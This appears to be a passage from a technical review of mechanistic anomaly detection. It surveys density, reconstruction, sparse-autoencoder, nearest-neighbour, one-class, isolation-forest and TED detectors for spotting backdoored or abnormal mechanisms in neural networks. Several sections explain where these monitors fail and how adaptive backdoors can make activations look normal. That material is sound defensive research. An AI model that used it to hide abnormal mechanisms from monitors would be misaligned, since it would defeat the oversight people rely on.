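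A flow trained on house numbers did not show the reverse failure of assigning higher density to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues explained this asymmetry with pixel statistics. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but the house-number images vary less around those averages, so they fall inside the region that CIFAR-10 covers. As a check, the researchers made images greyer, which moves every pixel value towards the middle, and the density of those images rose.

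A perfect model can show the same effect. Suppose 100 units follow independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the trusted set, and an anomaly shrinks the standard deviation to 0.5. The anomalous activations lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest, so their log density is 37.5 higher on average. A detector that flags low density therefore ranks nearly every anomaly as more normal than nearly every normal input, which gives an AUROC of almost 0.

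Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, extend a formula that covers such cases. If P is the normal distribution of the data, Q is the anomalous one and the model has learned P exactly, the average log density of normal data exceeds that of anomalies by

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as Q departs from P. If the normal data are much more varied than the anomalies, the difference in entropy can exceed the divergence, and the anomalies then get the higher density. In the example with 100 units, the divergence is 31.8 and the entropy falls by 69.3, so the result is 31.8 − 69.3 = −37.5.

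This is a concern for MAD because an abnormal mechanism may well be simpler than a normal one. For example, a chatbot's activations may vary less when it gives the same reply to every triggered prompt than when it writes a different answer each time.

Kim and colleagues review other explanations. Some researchers found that images that compress into small files get high densities. Others argued that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is much the same in all photographs, instead of what the pictures show. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that covers uses in particle physics, links the problem to directions in which the training data vary little, which can dominate the density. Researchers still disagree about how much of the problem comes from badly fitted models and how much from density itself.

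### Typicality and likelihood ratios

If anomalies can have densities that are too high, a natural remedy is to flag inputs whose density is either too high or too low. The typicality test does this by measuring how far an input's log density is from the average log density of normal data.

The typicality test suits high-dimensional data. With 100 standard Gaussian units, nearly all normal inputs lie at a distance of about 10 from the centre. Density is highest at the centre, but normal inputs almost never come near it. The test flags inputs at the centre, and would also catch most of the anomalies with half the usual standard deviation.

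But suppose an input sets one of the 100 units to 10 and the other 99 to 0. Its squared distance from the centre is 100, exactly the average for normal inputs, so its log density is exactly average too. The input passes both tests, although one unit is ten standard deviations from its mean. A trigger unit that fired strongly and suppressed all the others could produce this pattern.

Typicality tests also depend on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh's map makes the distribution uniform, so every point has the average log density and a typicality test never flags anything.

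A likelihood ratio avoids the coordinate problem. The designer picks a second, "background" distribution and flags inputs for which

p(h) / p_background(h)

is small. Changing the coordinates divides both densities by the same determinant, which cancels. In the example of the single unit, with a background that is uniform in h, the ratio at any point is 2h whether the designer records h, h² or h⁴.

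In return, the designer has to say what anomalies might look like. Using plain density also involves such a guess, though an unstated one, because it amounts to a ratio with a uniform background. The background could instead be a noisier version of the trusted data, a broader collection that contains the trusted data, or unlabelled inputs from deployment. According to Le Lan and Dinh, another paper from around the same time showed that no test can beat chance against an unspecified outlier distribution.

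A poorly chosen background can hide the anomaly. If the designer of the 20-bit detector uses all possible strings as the background, the ratio is 1 for every string, including the secret one. Similarly, a backdoor's trigger might be as rare in a large sample of web text as in the trusted set, so dividing by the density of web text would not distinguish the trigger.

### Do activations behave like images?

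Flows have done much better on tabular data. Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow on 47 datasets, and its density had an average AUROC of 0.858, higher than any of 13 other detectors. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, where most of the other detectors also scored below 0.5. Plain density also beat the typicality test overall.

Kim and colleagues' results on embeddings, the vectors a neural network uses to summarise an image or a text, are more relevant to MAD, although none of their tests involved an unusual mechanism. The flow beat all six other deep-learning detectors on nine of ten datasets, with an AUROC of 0.953 on CIFAR-10 embeddings, but it reached only 0.584 on house numbers and 0.501 on film reviews. Kim and colleagues consider a density model to have failed in the way image models did only if most other detectors beat it by a clear margin, so they don't count datasets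 on which every method does badly.

They attribute the good results on embeddings to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between features. When they reduced CIFAR-100 images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for detecting house numbers rose from 0.084 to 0.349, which is still worse than guessing. The embeddings they examined had 512 dimensions, while one layer of Meta's Llama 8B language model has 4,096 activations per token, so the results may not carry over to language models.

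More flexible flows did not always help. NICE, the flow that did best, is simpler than RealNVP but beat it on every overall measure for the tabular data. This is some evidence against the view that a richer model will find what a Gaussian misses.

There is little direct evidence on language-model activations. Johnston and colleagues found that a flow's density detected anomalies only slightly better than chance. But they had trained the flow on activations from the original language model, before the fine-tuning that introduced the abnormal behaviour, so it did not closely approximate the density of the trusted activations.

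Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, fitted much larger models to activations. They trained diffusion models of up to 3.4 billion parameters on one billion activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama models reading web text. To test the fit, they mixed real activations half and half with noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise, and put the result back into Llama 8B. This raised the language model's prediction loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for a sparse autoencoder, a standard tool that rebuilds activations from a small number of components.

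Another of their measures, the Fréchet distance, compares the means and covariances of real and generated activations. On the smaller Llama model, the best diffusion model scored 0.53, compared with 0.22 between two sets of real activations. This is a good fit, but the measure uses only means and covariances, so we can't tell from it whether the diffusion model has learned the relations that a Gaussian misses.

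Luo and colleagues suggest that a high denoising error might indicate unusual activations, but they report no anomaly-detection results. Their model covers one token at a time, so a detector built on it could miss an unusual combination of activations at different positions in a prompt. The model also learned from web text, so the detector would flag activations that are unusual for web text rather than for a particular trusted set. Trusted sets are far smaller than the billion vectors used to train the model; Keenan and colleagues, for example, had 4,409 samples.

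A designer would also have to decide whether low or high densities count as suspicious. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses a related kind of density model to detect attempts to copy an intrusion detector by querying it. It flags low densities but warns that this choice has to be calibrated for the data and the model, which is hard to do without labelled anomalies.

### The best remaining argument for density

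Density works best for activations that the trusted distribution cannot produce. No invertible change of coordinates can turn a density of zero into a positive one, so an exact model would flag these activations in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, so their proofs don't cover this case. They defend the assumption by pointing out that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes every image possible. Another paper they discuss assumes that normal and anomalous data never overlap, and concludes that the failures on images come from badly estimated densities.

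For MAD, the assumption of no overlap is reasonable in principle, because the trusted set is supposed to exclude abnormal mechanisms. If a mechanism's activations never occur under the trusted distribution, a perfect density model catches every use of it. This includes the secret 20-bit string, if the designer has excluded it from the trusted distribution.

But in that case a perfect model of the inputs would also catch the string. The activations help by making the gap easier to learn. From the strings alone, the designer would need an average of about 15 million random draws to see all of the other 1,048,575 strings and notice that one is missing. The rule that flags a previously silent unit needed only 10,000 draws, and it doesn't model all the activations in detail.

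From a finite sample, the designer also can't tell whether an event never happens or happens only rarely. If it doesn't occur in 4,409 independent trusted inputs, the designer can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about one in 1,500. Even a perfect model would flag harmless events that never occur in the trusted data, such as a new way of defending the vault.

Density modeling is therefore most promising when applied to a few internal variables that the output depends on, chosen so that normal inputs share a small number of patterns and a new mechanism breaks them. In the 20-bit network, the first bit and the hidden unit are such variables. To find them in a real network, the designer would need to know which internal differences matter, and a density model can't identify those differences.

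## What does reconstruction error on activations reveal?

A density model has to estimate how common every pattern of activations is. Reconstruction methods set an easier task, which is to compress the trusted activations and restore them. The detector works in four steps:

1. Record the model's activations h at one layer for every trusted input.
2. Train a compressor on them. An encoder turns h into a shorter code, and a decoder turns the code into a rebuilt activation ĥ. Training minimises the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² on the trusted set.
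3. Run a new input through the model, rebuild its activation and use the squared error as the anomaly score.
4. Flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold set on held-out trusted inputs.

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, give the usual reasoning. A compressor trained only on normal data should reconstruct normal data well and anomalies badly, because it was not trained on them.

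The simplest compressor uses principal components. It keeps the d directions in which the trusted activations vary most and discards the rest:

ĥ = μ + VVᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the trusted mean and the columns of V are the d directions. The error is whatever part of h − μ lies outside those directions. Mahalanobis distance counts that part too, but it also counts unusual values along the directions that the compressor keeps.

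### Far from the data with no error

Suppose two units always have equal activations on the trusted set, so the data lie along the direction (1, 1). Each unit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and never goes beyond 3. One number is enough to encode each data point, so the code is the average of the two activations, and the decoder sets both units to that average.

| Activation | Code | Rebuilt activation | Distance from the mean | Error (distance) |
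|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0 |
| (10, 10) | 10 | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1.4 | √2 ≈ 1.4 |

The point (1, −1) is as close to the mean as (1, 1), and each of its values is ordinary, but it breaks the rule that the units agree. *Estimation of Dimensions Contributing to Detected Anomalies with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) lists the ability to detect such points as an advantage of methods that compress the data, because a detector that checks each dimension separately would miss them.

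The point (10, 10) is far outside the trusted range but has zero reconstruction error. Mahalanobis distance with a shrinkage of 0.05 would flag both points, with a d² of about 103 for (10, 10) and 40 for (1, −1). Whether (10, 10) should be flagged depends on the model. If the activations are large only because the input was, as in the adding network, a MAD detector should pass it. If the large value triggers a new mechanism in a later layer, the reconstruction error at this layer won't reveal it.

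Reconstruction error can also miss new combinations of familiar features. Suppose one pair of units responds to fur and another pair to wheels, with varying strength, and every trusted photograph has fur or wheels but not both. A compressor with a two-number code stores the strength of each pair, so it will exactly rebuild the activations for a furry object on wheels.

The three-unit model that answers questions about true and false statements is another such case. Its activations for wrong answers are the trusted activations with their signs reversed. A principal-components compressor centred on zero makes the same error on h and −h, so its AUROC is 0.5 however many directions it keeps. A nonlinear compressor with a two-number code could do better by storing h₁ and h₂ and rebuilding h₃ as their product, which would give every wrong answer a squared error of 4. With a three-number code, it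 could copy all three units and make no error.

### Autoencoders that rebuild anomalies

An autoencoder is a neural network that encodes and decodes data, so it can follow curved patterns that principal components can't. However, Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that autoencoders often also reconstruct inputs that lie outside the trusted data well.

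In principal component analysis, every point μ + Vc provably has zero reconstruction error, where μ is the data mean, V contains the principal components and c is any code. A point can therefore lie arbitrarily far from the data without a higher anomaly score. The same holds for a fully trained autoencoder with only linear layers. Most modern autoencoders use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Near the edge of the data only a few of these units are active, and further out no more of them switch on or off. The network then behaves like a linear one, so it can continue to reconstruct points accurately well beyond the data.

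Bouman and Heskes tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then generated images from codes across the whole range and looked for ones it rebuilt well. One such image resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. With an autoencoder trained on 0 and 1, they found a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, against a lowest normal error of 1.61.

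The autoencoder's code had only two numbers, which rules out a common explanation for such failures, that an autoencoder with too long a code learns to copy its input.

These anomalies were found by a deliberate search, so they show that a low error doesn't prove an input is normal, but not how often ordinary anomalies would go undetected. The failures also varied with the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some regions of low error disappeared during training and then came back. The designer can't tell from normal data alone whether a particular autoencoder has the problem. The search would be harder for activations, because an attacker would need an input that makes the model produce the required activations. But anomalies can also go undetected without a search. Bouman and Heskes cite several earlier experiments in which autoencoders reconstructed unseen anomalies well,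 including one in which some anomalies had high errors and others had errors within the normal range.

One remedy is to check the code as well as the error. In the two-unit example, this would catch a code of 10, which is far outside the trusted range of −3 to 3. With principal components, however, adding a distance for the code mostly restores the Mahalanobis distance, including its false alarm on inputs that are merely large. Checking the code also doesn't help with anomalies whose codes lie close to normal ones. Bouman and Heskes warn that distances and densities in the code space don't always work in practice.

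### Allowing for normal variation

Squared error weights errors of the same size equally in every unit. Suppose one unit normally varies from its reconstructed value by about 10 and another by about 0.1. An error of 5 in the first unit is ordinary and an error of 0.5 in the second is extreme, but their squared errors are 25 and 0.25.

An and Cho address this with a variational autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder output probability distributions instead of single values. The detector draws several codes from the encoder's distribution. For each code, the decoder gives a mean and a variance for every unit, and the detector calculates how probable the original activation is under them. It averages these probabilities to get the "reconstruction probability" and treats low values as anomalous. In the example, the miss of 5 lowers the log probability by 0.125 and the miss of 0.5 lowers it by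 12.5.

An and Cho trained their detector on normal data from MNIST, treating each digit in turn as the anomaly, and from a collection of network intrusions. They report that it outperformed detectors based on ordinary autoencoders and principal components. They also argue that its threshold is more objective, because a probability of 1% means the same thing for any data. This is not true of continuous activations, because the decoder then gives a density, which depends on the coordinates.

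Reconstruction error may not be the best anomaly score to take from an autoencoder. *Interpreting Rate-Distortion of Variational Autoencoder and Using Model Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection* (2020) argues that a score from the encoder alone is simpler and more efficient. Most recent detectors based on sparse autoencoders also use the encoder alone.

### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder's code is much longer than the activation, but only a few of its entries are nonzero for any one input. Each entry is called a feature and has its own direction in activation space. The rebuilt activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Researchers use sparse autoencoders mainly because many features match concepts people can name.

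The sum never matches the activation exactly. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder in three language models reading ordinary text. They divided it into

- absent features, which a larger sparse autoencoder would learn
- other error that a linear function of the activation can predict
- nonlinear error, which no such function can predict, and which in the middle layers stayed about the same as the autoencoders grew.

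The size of the remainder was surprisingly predictable. A linear function of the activation typically explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared error, and larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. A high error may therefore mean only that the input is a kind of ordinary text that sparse autoencoders always reconstruct poorly. Fitting a linear function to the errors on trusted data, then subtracting the error it predicts for each input, might remove some of these false alarms.

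### Counting new features

The designer can also ignore the reconstruction error and count the active features that were never active on the trusted set. Johnston and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders trained on the original language models, and the count performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance.

The reconstruction error and the count of active features that were silent on the trusted set can disagree, depending on the autoencoder's training data. Suppose a backdoor trigger adds a vector of length 3 in a direction that no trusted activation uses. An autoencoder trained only on trusted data probably has no feature for that direction, so the squared error rises by about 9 and the count stays at zero. An autoencoder trained on a large sample of web text may have a feature for the trigger, in which case the error stays low but the count rises. Neither score detects familiar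 features in a new combination, and the count raises the same false alarms as the earlier test for silent units.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two kinds of evidence in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here x is the activation, s is the median squared error in training, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature was active in training. A feature that was active half the time has a weight of 0, and one that was active once in a thousand times has a weight of 6.9. (A feature that was never active would have an infinite weight, so the designer has to set a minimum for pᵢ.)

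The energy score was tested on a small language model trained from scratch on simple stories without typos. When 20% of the words had a typo, the score separated the altered stories from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.762 for Mahalanobis distance. When 80% of the words had a typo, the AUROCs were 0.999 and 0.982. The two scores were almost uncorrelated at the 20% rate, so they may catch different inputs.

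Suresh and colleagues present this as extending OOD detection from the input to the model's internal processing. Typos do change that processing, since a story with one in every word activated nearly 30% more features. But the test's labels record only whether the text had typos, not whether the model used an unusual mechanism. The detector is measuring how strange the text is. Its average energy score was 528 for the training stories, 558 for modern poetry, 569 for stories with typos in half the words and 600 for Shakespeare.

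### Familiar features at lower strength

Two studies of image classifiers use the sparse code but not the reconstruction error. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the features active in an image with the average for the class that the classifier chose, at several layers. On images from new classes, its average AUROC was 0.924 for a Vision Transformer, compared with 0.894 for Mahalanobis distance. For a ResNet-50 it was 0.896, barely above the next-best method's 0.893. A nearest-neighbour method also improved when it used several layers, so some of the gain came from the extra layers.

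*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) examines which features of a Vision Transformer are activated by images from outside its training classes. Unfamiliar images that the model labelled "plant pot" activated the features typical of plant pots, but more weakly than real plant pots do, and hardly activated those of an unrelated class, rosehip. The same pattern held across other classes and datasets. A detector based on it had an AUROC of 0.873, just below the 0.876 of the relative Mahalanobis distance. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detector accepted 41.0% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 43.4% for the relative Mahalanobis distance.

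This is some evidence that classifiers often mislabel unfamiliar images by their usual process, and a MAD detector arguably shouldn't flag such errors. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Oh and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoder only on familiar classes. The autoencoder could describe a new image only with features learned from those classes, and anything new would have ended up in the part of the activations it didn't reconstruct, which their score leaves out.

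### Predicting a step of the computation

All of these detectors reconstruct a layer's activations from those same activations, so they test whether the activations look like trusted ones, but not how the network got from one layer to the next. A transcoder comes closer to testing that step. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applies transcoders to a language model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. The transcoder converts a block's input into a few active features and uses them to predict the block's output.

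The transcoder's error is a sparse, nonlinear version of the residual between layers. If a unit in the block's output always matches a unit in its input on trusted data, an input of 1 and an output of −1 give an error of 2, whereas an autoencoder for the output alone would not flag the −1. As with the residual, the error disappears if the transcoder has learned the exception.

Predicting the output seems to sacrifice little accuracy. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained matching transcoders and sparse autoencoders on an image generator, and at equal sparsity the transcoders' errors were similar or slightly lower in all six comparisons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a model whose MLP computation is known by design, and the transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower and its features matched the true ones more closely. Both studies measured how well the tools fit a model, not how well they detect anomalies.

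A cross-layer transcoder covers more of the computation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes each block's output as a sum of contributions from features at that layer and all earlier ones. A large error would then mean that the output doesn't follow in the usual way from those features. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), these transcoders usually need fewer active features for the same error, but take more computing power to train and more memory to run.

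Neither kind of transcoder tests the attention blocks, which move information between tokens. If an attention block changes the answer by copying a trigger from early in the prompt to the last token, the later MLP blocks may all process their inputs as usual, and the transcoder's error will stay low.

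## What do nearest-neighbour, one-class and isolation methods add?

Compressors and density models replace the trusted activations with a fitted description, which may be wrong. A designer can instead keep the trusted activations and compare each new one with them directly. This requires no assumption about the overall shape of the trusted data, whereas Mahalanobis distance assumes a single bell curve.

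### Distance to the nearest trusted activations

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) applied the simplest version to image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They divided each feature vector by its length and stored the results for the training images. A new image's anomaly score is the distance from its feature vector z to the k-th nearest stored one:

r_k(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

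This score catches the wrong answers in the three-unit example. The trusted activations take only four values. A right answer matches one of them exactly and scores 0, as long as at least k trusted inputs share that value. A wrong answer is 2 away from the nearest trusted value, or 1.15 after normalising.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the average AUROC over five collections of unfamiliar images was 0.946, compared with 0.865 for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers (0.978 against 0.955) but much worse on photographs of places (0.696 against 0.899). On an ImageNet classifier, the averages were 0.844 and 0.555 respectively. The energy score, which uses only the classifier's outputs, was higher than both at 0.862.

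Some of the advantage probably comes from normalising, which also helps Mahalanobis distance. In a test on another ImageNet classifier, the nearest-neighbour detector, set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted about 99% of unfamiliar ones without normalising and 38% with it.

The nearest-neighbour search takes little time. Comparing each image with all of the roughly one million ImageNet training images added about 3 milliseconds to the classifier's 7 milliseconds. Using a random 1% of them, with k reduced from 1,000 to 10, removed almost all of the extra time and lowered the AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.906.

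Nearest-neighbour distance is also a density estimate, because a small r_k means k trusted activations fit into a small volume. Sun and colleagues proved that a threshold on this distance matches the best possible rule under the estimated densities, if anomalies are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region. Using plain density relies on the same unstated assumption. Changing the coordinates can still change which activations are neighbours.

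### When distances even out

Plain distance counts every unit equally, so variation in irrelevant units can hide differences in the useful ones. Suppose the layer in the three-unit example also has 1,000 unrelated units that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Two random activations are now about 45 apart, give or take 1. A wrong answer adds 4 to the squared distance from the closest group of trusted activations, which raises the distance by only about 0.04, too little to detect against that random variation.

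Real activations are more correlated than this, so the problem is usually milder. Its severity also depends on training. When Sun and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to give images of the same class similar activations, the share of unfamiliar images their detector accepted fell from 29% to 11%. A MAD designer can't easily do the same, because retraining the model could change the mechanisms the detector is supposed to monitor.

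### Local outlier factor and several legitimate mechanisms

A trusted set may contain several legitimate mechanisms, some of which produce much more varied activations than others. A single distance threshold then has to be loose enough for the most varied mechanism, which makes it too loose for the others.

*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It starts from Hawkins's definition of an outlier as an observation different enough "to arouse suspicion that it was generated by a different mechanism". Hawkins used "mechanism" to mean the process that produces the data, which for activations includes the model's own computation.

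The local outlier factor (LOF) of a point p takes three steps:

1. For each of p's k nearest neighbours o, take the larger of two numbers: the distance from p to o, and the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour. This "reachability distance" smooths out accidental small gaps.
2. Define the local density of p as 1 divided by the average reachability distance.
3. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of p.

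The local outlier factor (LOF) is close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster, whether the cluster is dense or sparse. It is higher for points whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours.

Suppose one mechanism gives a unit the trusted values 0, 1, 2, …, 10, and another gives it 20.0, 20.1, 20.2, …, 21.0. The table compares two new values, with k = 2.

| New value | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to second neighbour | LOF |
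|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, inside the loose group | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 21.5, well outside the tight group | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.7 |

A single Gaussian fitted to both groups ranks the second value as more normal. Nearest-neighbour distance scores the two values equally. Only LOF accounts for a gap of 0.5 being ordinary for the first mechanism and large for the second.

The choice of k matters more when mechanisms differ in frequency. If a legitimate mechanism appears five times in the trusted set and k is 20, most neighbours of a new example of it will come from other mechanisms, and LOF may flag the example. The LOF implementation in Weka, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, takes the highest LOF over 10 to 40 neighbours by default, which would not help here. Repeated activations are also a problem, because if there are more than k identical copies of a point, its local density is infinite,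 a case that Breunig and colleagues set aside.

LOF also has the problem with irrelevant units, because it uses the same distances. In the language-model experiments by Johnston and colleagues, its results correlated at 0.97 with those of Mahalanobis distance, so the local comparison seems to have made little difference there.

### One-class methods

One-class methods learn a boundary around the trusted data instead of measuring density everywhere. The best known is the one-class support vector machine, which scores a new activation h by its similarity to selected trusted activations hᵢ:

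score = ρ − Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖²)

Training determines the weights αᵢ, which sum to 1, and the offset ρ. Most weights are zero, so the detector stores only the trusted activations on or outside the boundary. The designer sets γ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and ν, the largest share of trusted activations that may lie outside the boundary. Training compares pairs of trusted activations, about 10 million pairs for a set of 4,409, so the computation grows quickly with the size of the set.

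The boundary can have any shape, but γ is hard to choose without example anomalies. In the three-unit example with equal weights, the average similarity is higher for right answers than for wrong ones by ¼(1 − e^(−4γ))³. This difference is 0.24 when γ is 1 but only 0.000015 when γ is 0.01. If γ is too large, the detector accepts only inputs very close to a trusted activation and rejects ordinary new ones.

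Deep support vector data description (Deep SVDD), which Lukas Ruff and others introduced in 2018, replaces the fixed similarity with a neural network G. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives its training loss as

(1/N) Σ ‖G(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

The first term pulls the trusted inputs towards a fixed centre c, and the second penalises large weights Wˡ in each layer. The anomaly score is the squared distance ‖G(x; W) − c‖². In another version, which has an adjustable radius, ν again limits the share of outliers, according to the survey *One-Class Classification* (2021). Scoring an input takes one run of G, but the designer has to train G first.

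The loss can reach zero without G learning anything useful. If all the weights are zero, G gives every input the same output, and if that output equals c, the loss is zero and no input is scored as anomalous. Designers can avoid this collapse by restricting the network's architecture, such as by omitting bias terms. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) proposes two alternatives, training with injected noise or penalising outputs that vary too little. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as a weakness, and adds that the centre and radius are usually estimated by rules of thumb, which can be far from the best fit.

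Even without a full collapse, Deep SVDD may discard the evidence that MAD needs. Suppose G takes a layer's activations as input, and one unit is zero on the whole trusted set but responds to a trigger. During training, G always multiplies the weights from that unit by zero, so the first term of the loss doesn't depend on them. Only the penalty affects these weights, and it shrinks them towards zero, so a fully trained detector would ignore the trigger.

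Having several legitimate mechanisms can cause a similar loss. Ruff and colleagues interpret Deep SVDD as clustering with a single prototype, so G has to map every mechanism to the same centre. If a unit is near −10 for one mechanism and near 10 for another, G can do this by ignoring the unit. It would then also accept an abnormal value of 0.

### Isolation forests

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed isolating anomalies directly instead of describing normal data. Their method builds many random trees:

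1. Draw a small random sample of the reference data.
2. Pick a unit at random and cut the sample at a random value between that unit's lowest and highest values.
3. Keep cutting each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a height limit.

A point far from the others usually needs few cuts. The score compares its average path length E[h] over all trees with c(n), the average for a sample of size n:

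s = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

and H(i) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The defaults in Weka's *IsolationForest* are 100 trees and samples of 256, for which c is about 10.2. An average path of 4 cuts gives a score of 2^(−4/10.2), or 0.76, and a path of 10.2 gives 0.5. Scores near 1 indicate an anomaly.

Isolation forest is fast because it uses small samples, and its running time grows linearly with the data. Liu and colleagues report that it compares favourably with LOF in accuracy and speed. They also report that it works well when the data have many irrelevant attributes or when the training data contain no anomalies. Pelletier (2024) proved in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* that it is effective at finding geometrically isolated points within a sample.

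A MAD anomaly may not be isolated in that sense. A silent unit is constant on the trusted set, so no tree can cut on it, and the trigger does not affect the score. In the three-unit example, two cuts on different units leave the third unit constant, so right and wrong answers reach the same depth and the AUROC is about 0.5.

An isolation forest can easily miss an anomaly in a single unit, even when that unit varies. With samples of 256 inputs, the usual height limit is 8, so an input passes at most 800 cuts in 100 trees. In a layer of 4,096 units that all vary, there is at least an 82% chance that none of these cuts uses a given unit. The extended isolation forest, one of the variants in the software package *Isolation-Based Outlier Detection* (2024), cuts along random combinations of units. This allows a silent unit to affect the path, but its effect may be small among thousands of others.

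### Results on the same features

Sun and colleagues compared several of these methods on the CIFAR-10 classifier whose training had pulled images of the same class together. The right-hand column gives the share of unfamiliar images each method accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | AUROC | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.979 | 11.1% |
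| Mahalanobis distance, one mean per class | 0.972 | 16.5% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.935 | 40.1% |
| Principal components | 0.831 | 37.3% |
| Isolation forest | 0.770 | 65.5% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.652 | 52.3% |

The comparison covers one classifier and was run by the developers of the winning method. Still, there is a large gap between the neighbour methods and the isolation forest, and a small one between nearest neighbours and a Gaussian for each class. The anomalies were unfamiliar images, so the ranking might differ for unusual mechanisms.

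### TED and the path through the layers

All of these methods score a layer by itself. Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, use neighbours to compare layers. Their method, TED, works on classifiers:

1. Store the activations of a few clean inputs from each class at every layer, for instance 20 images per class for CIFAR-10.
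2. Run a new input through the classifier and note the predicted class.
3. At each layer, sort the stored inputs by distance from the new one, and record the rank of the nearest input from the predicted class.
4. Fit a principal-components outlier detector to the lists of ranks for the clean inputs, and flag new inputs whose lists don't fit.

A real airplane might have the ranks 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, because other airplanes are among its closest neighbours throughout. A frog that the network labels "airplane" because of a checkerboard might have the ranks 35, 28, 12, 1, 1, because its closest neighbours are frogs at first and airplanes only near the end.

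TED uses ranks because distances in layers of different sizes aren't comparable. The ranks still depend on ordinary distance within each layer, so rescaling some of the units could change the ranks.

To test TED, Mo and colleagues designed a backdoor that works only on images from one class. A generator makes a separate trigger for each image, and the trigger has no effect on other images. They compared TED with Beatrix, a detector based on correlations between features. On CIFAR-10, TED caught all the images that set off the backdoor, while Beatrix caught 90%. On traffic signs, both caught all of them.

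The more informative result comes from images that carried a trigger but belonged to classes where the trigger has no effect, so the network still labelled them correctly. These are strange inputs that the model handles more or less as usual. TED flagged 4% of them on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% on traffic signs, while Beatrix flagged 47% and 63%.

TED did worse than Beatrix against an earlier backdoor with varying triggers, catching 91.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images compared with Beatrix's 99%. In a small network, TED's performance also depended on which layers it used. Its AUROC against another backdoor was 0.742 with only the convolutional layers and 0.985 with the other layers included.

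### Is an unusual path an unusual mechanism?

TED comes closer to testing a mechanism than a detector that scores one layer does, because it checks whether the network's output matches the class the input resembled in earlier layers. If the network had no backdoor, TED would probably not flag the same frog with a checkerboard, because the network would label it "frog" and keep it near other frogs.

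The three-unit example shows why comparing layers helps. Suppose an earlier layer contains only h₁ and h₂, which determine the right answer. An input that should get "yes" has the same values in that layer as many trusted inputs that got "yes". If the model answers "no", the nearest trusted input that got "no" is farther away than all of them. With 100 trusted inputs for each combination of values, it ranks 101st instead of first.

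However, the path only measures resemblance, so an activation can be close to the airplanes because of features that had no influence on the label. An ordinary misclassification can also produce the same path as a backdoor. If a classifier mistakes an unusual cat for a dog through its normal process, the cat's activations may start among cats and end among dogs. TED also has little to detect if an abnormal mechanism gives the same label as the normal one and leaves the neighbours unchanged.

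TED also needs a fixed set of classes. It can work on language models that classify text, and it reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.95 on two backdoors in BERT models that detect toxic tweets. A chatbot that writes free-form replies has no predicted class, so the designer would have to define classes, perhaps by grouping similar replies.

An attacker who knows about TED can try to make the path look normal. Mo and colleagues trained backdoors with three extra objectives meant to do this, and TED still caught every triggered image. They acknowledged that a backdoor could evade TED if its activations stayed among those of the target class at every layer. *TED-LaST* (2025) reports that TED can be vulnerable to attacks that adapt to it. *TED++* (2025) reports that ranking activations relative to a tube around each class's data works even with very few clean examples.

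## Does training on known anomalies help against unforeseen ones?

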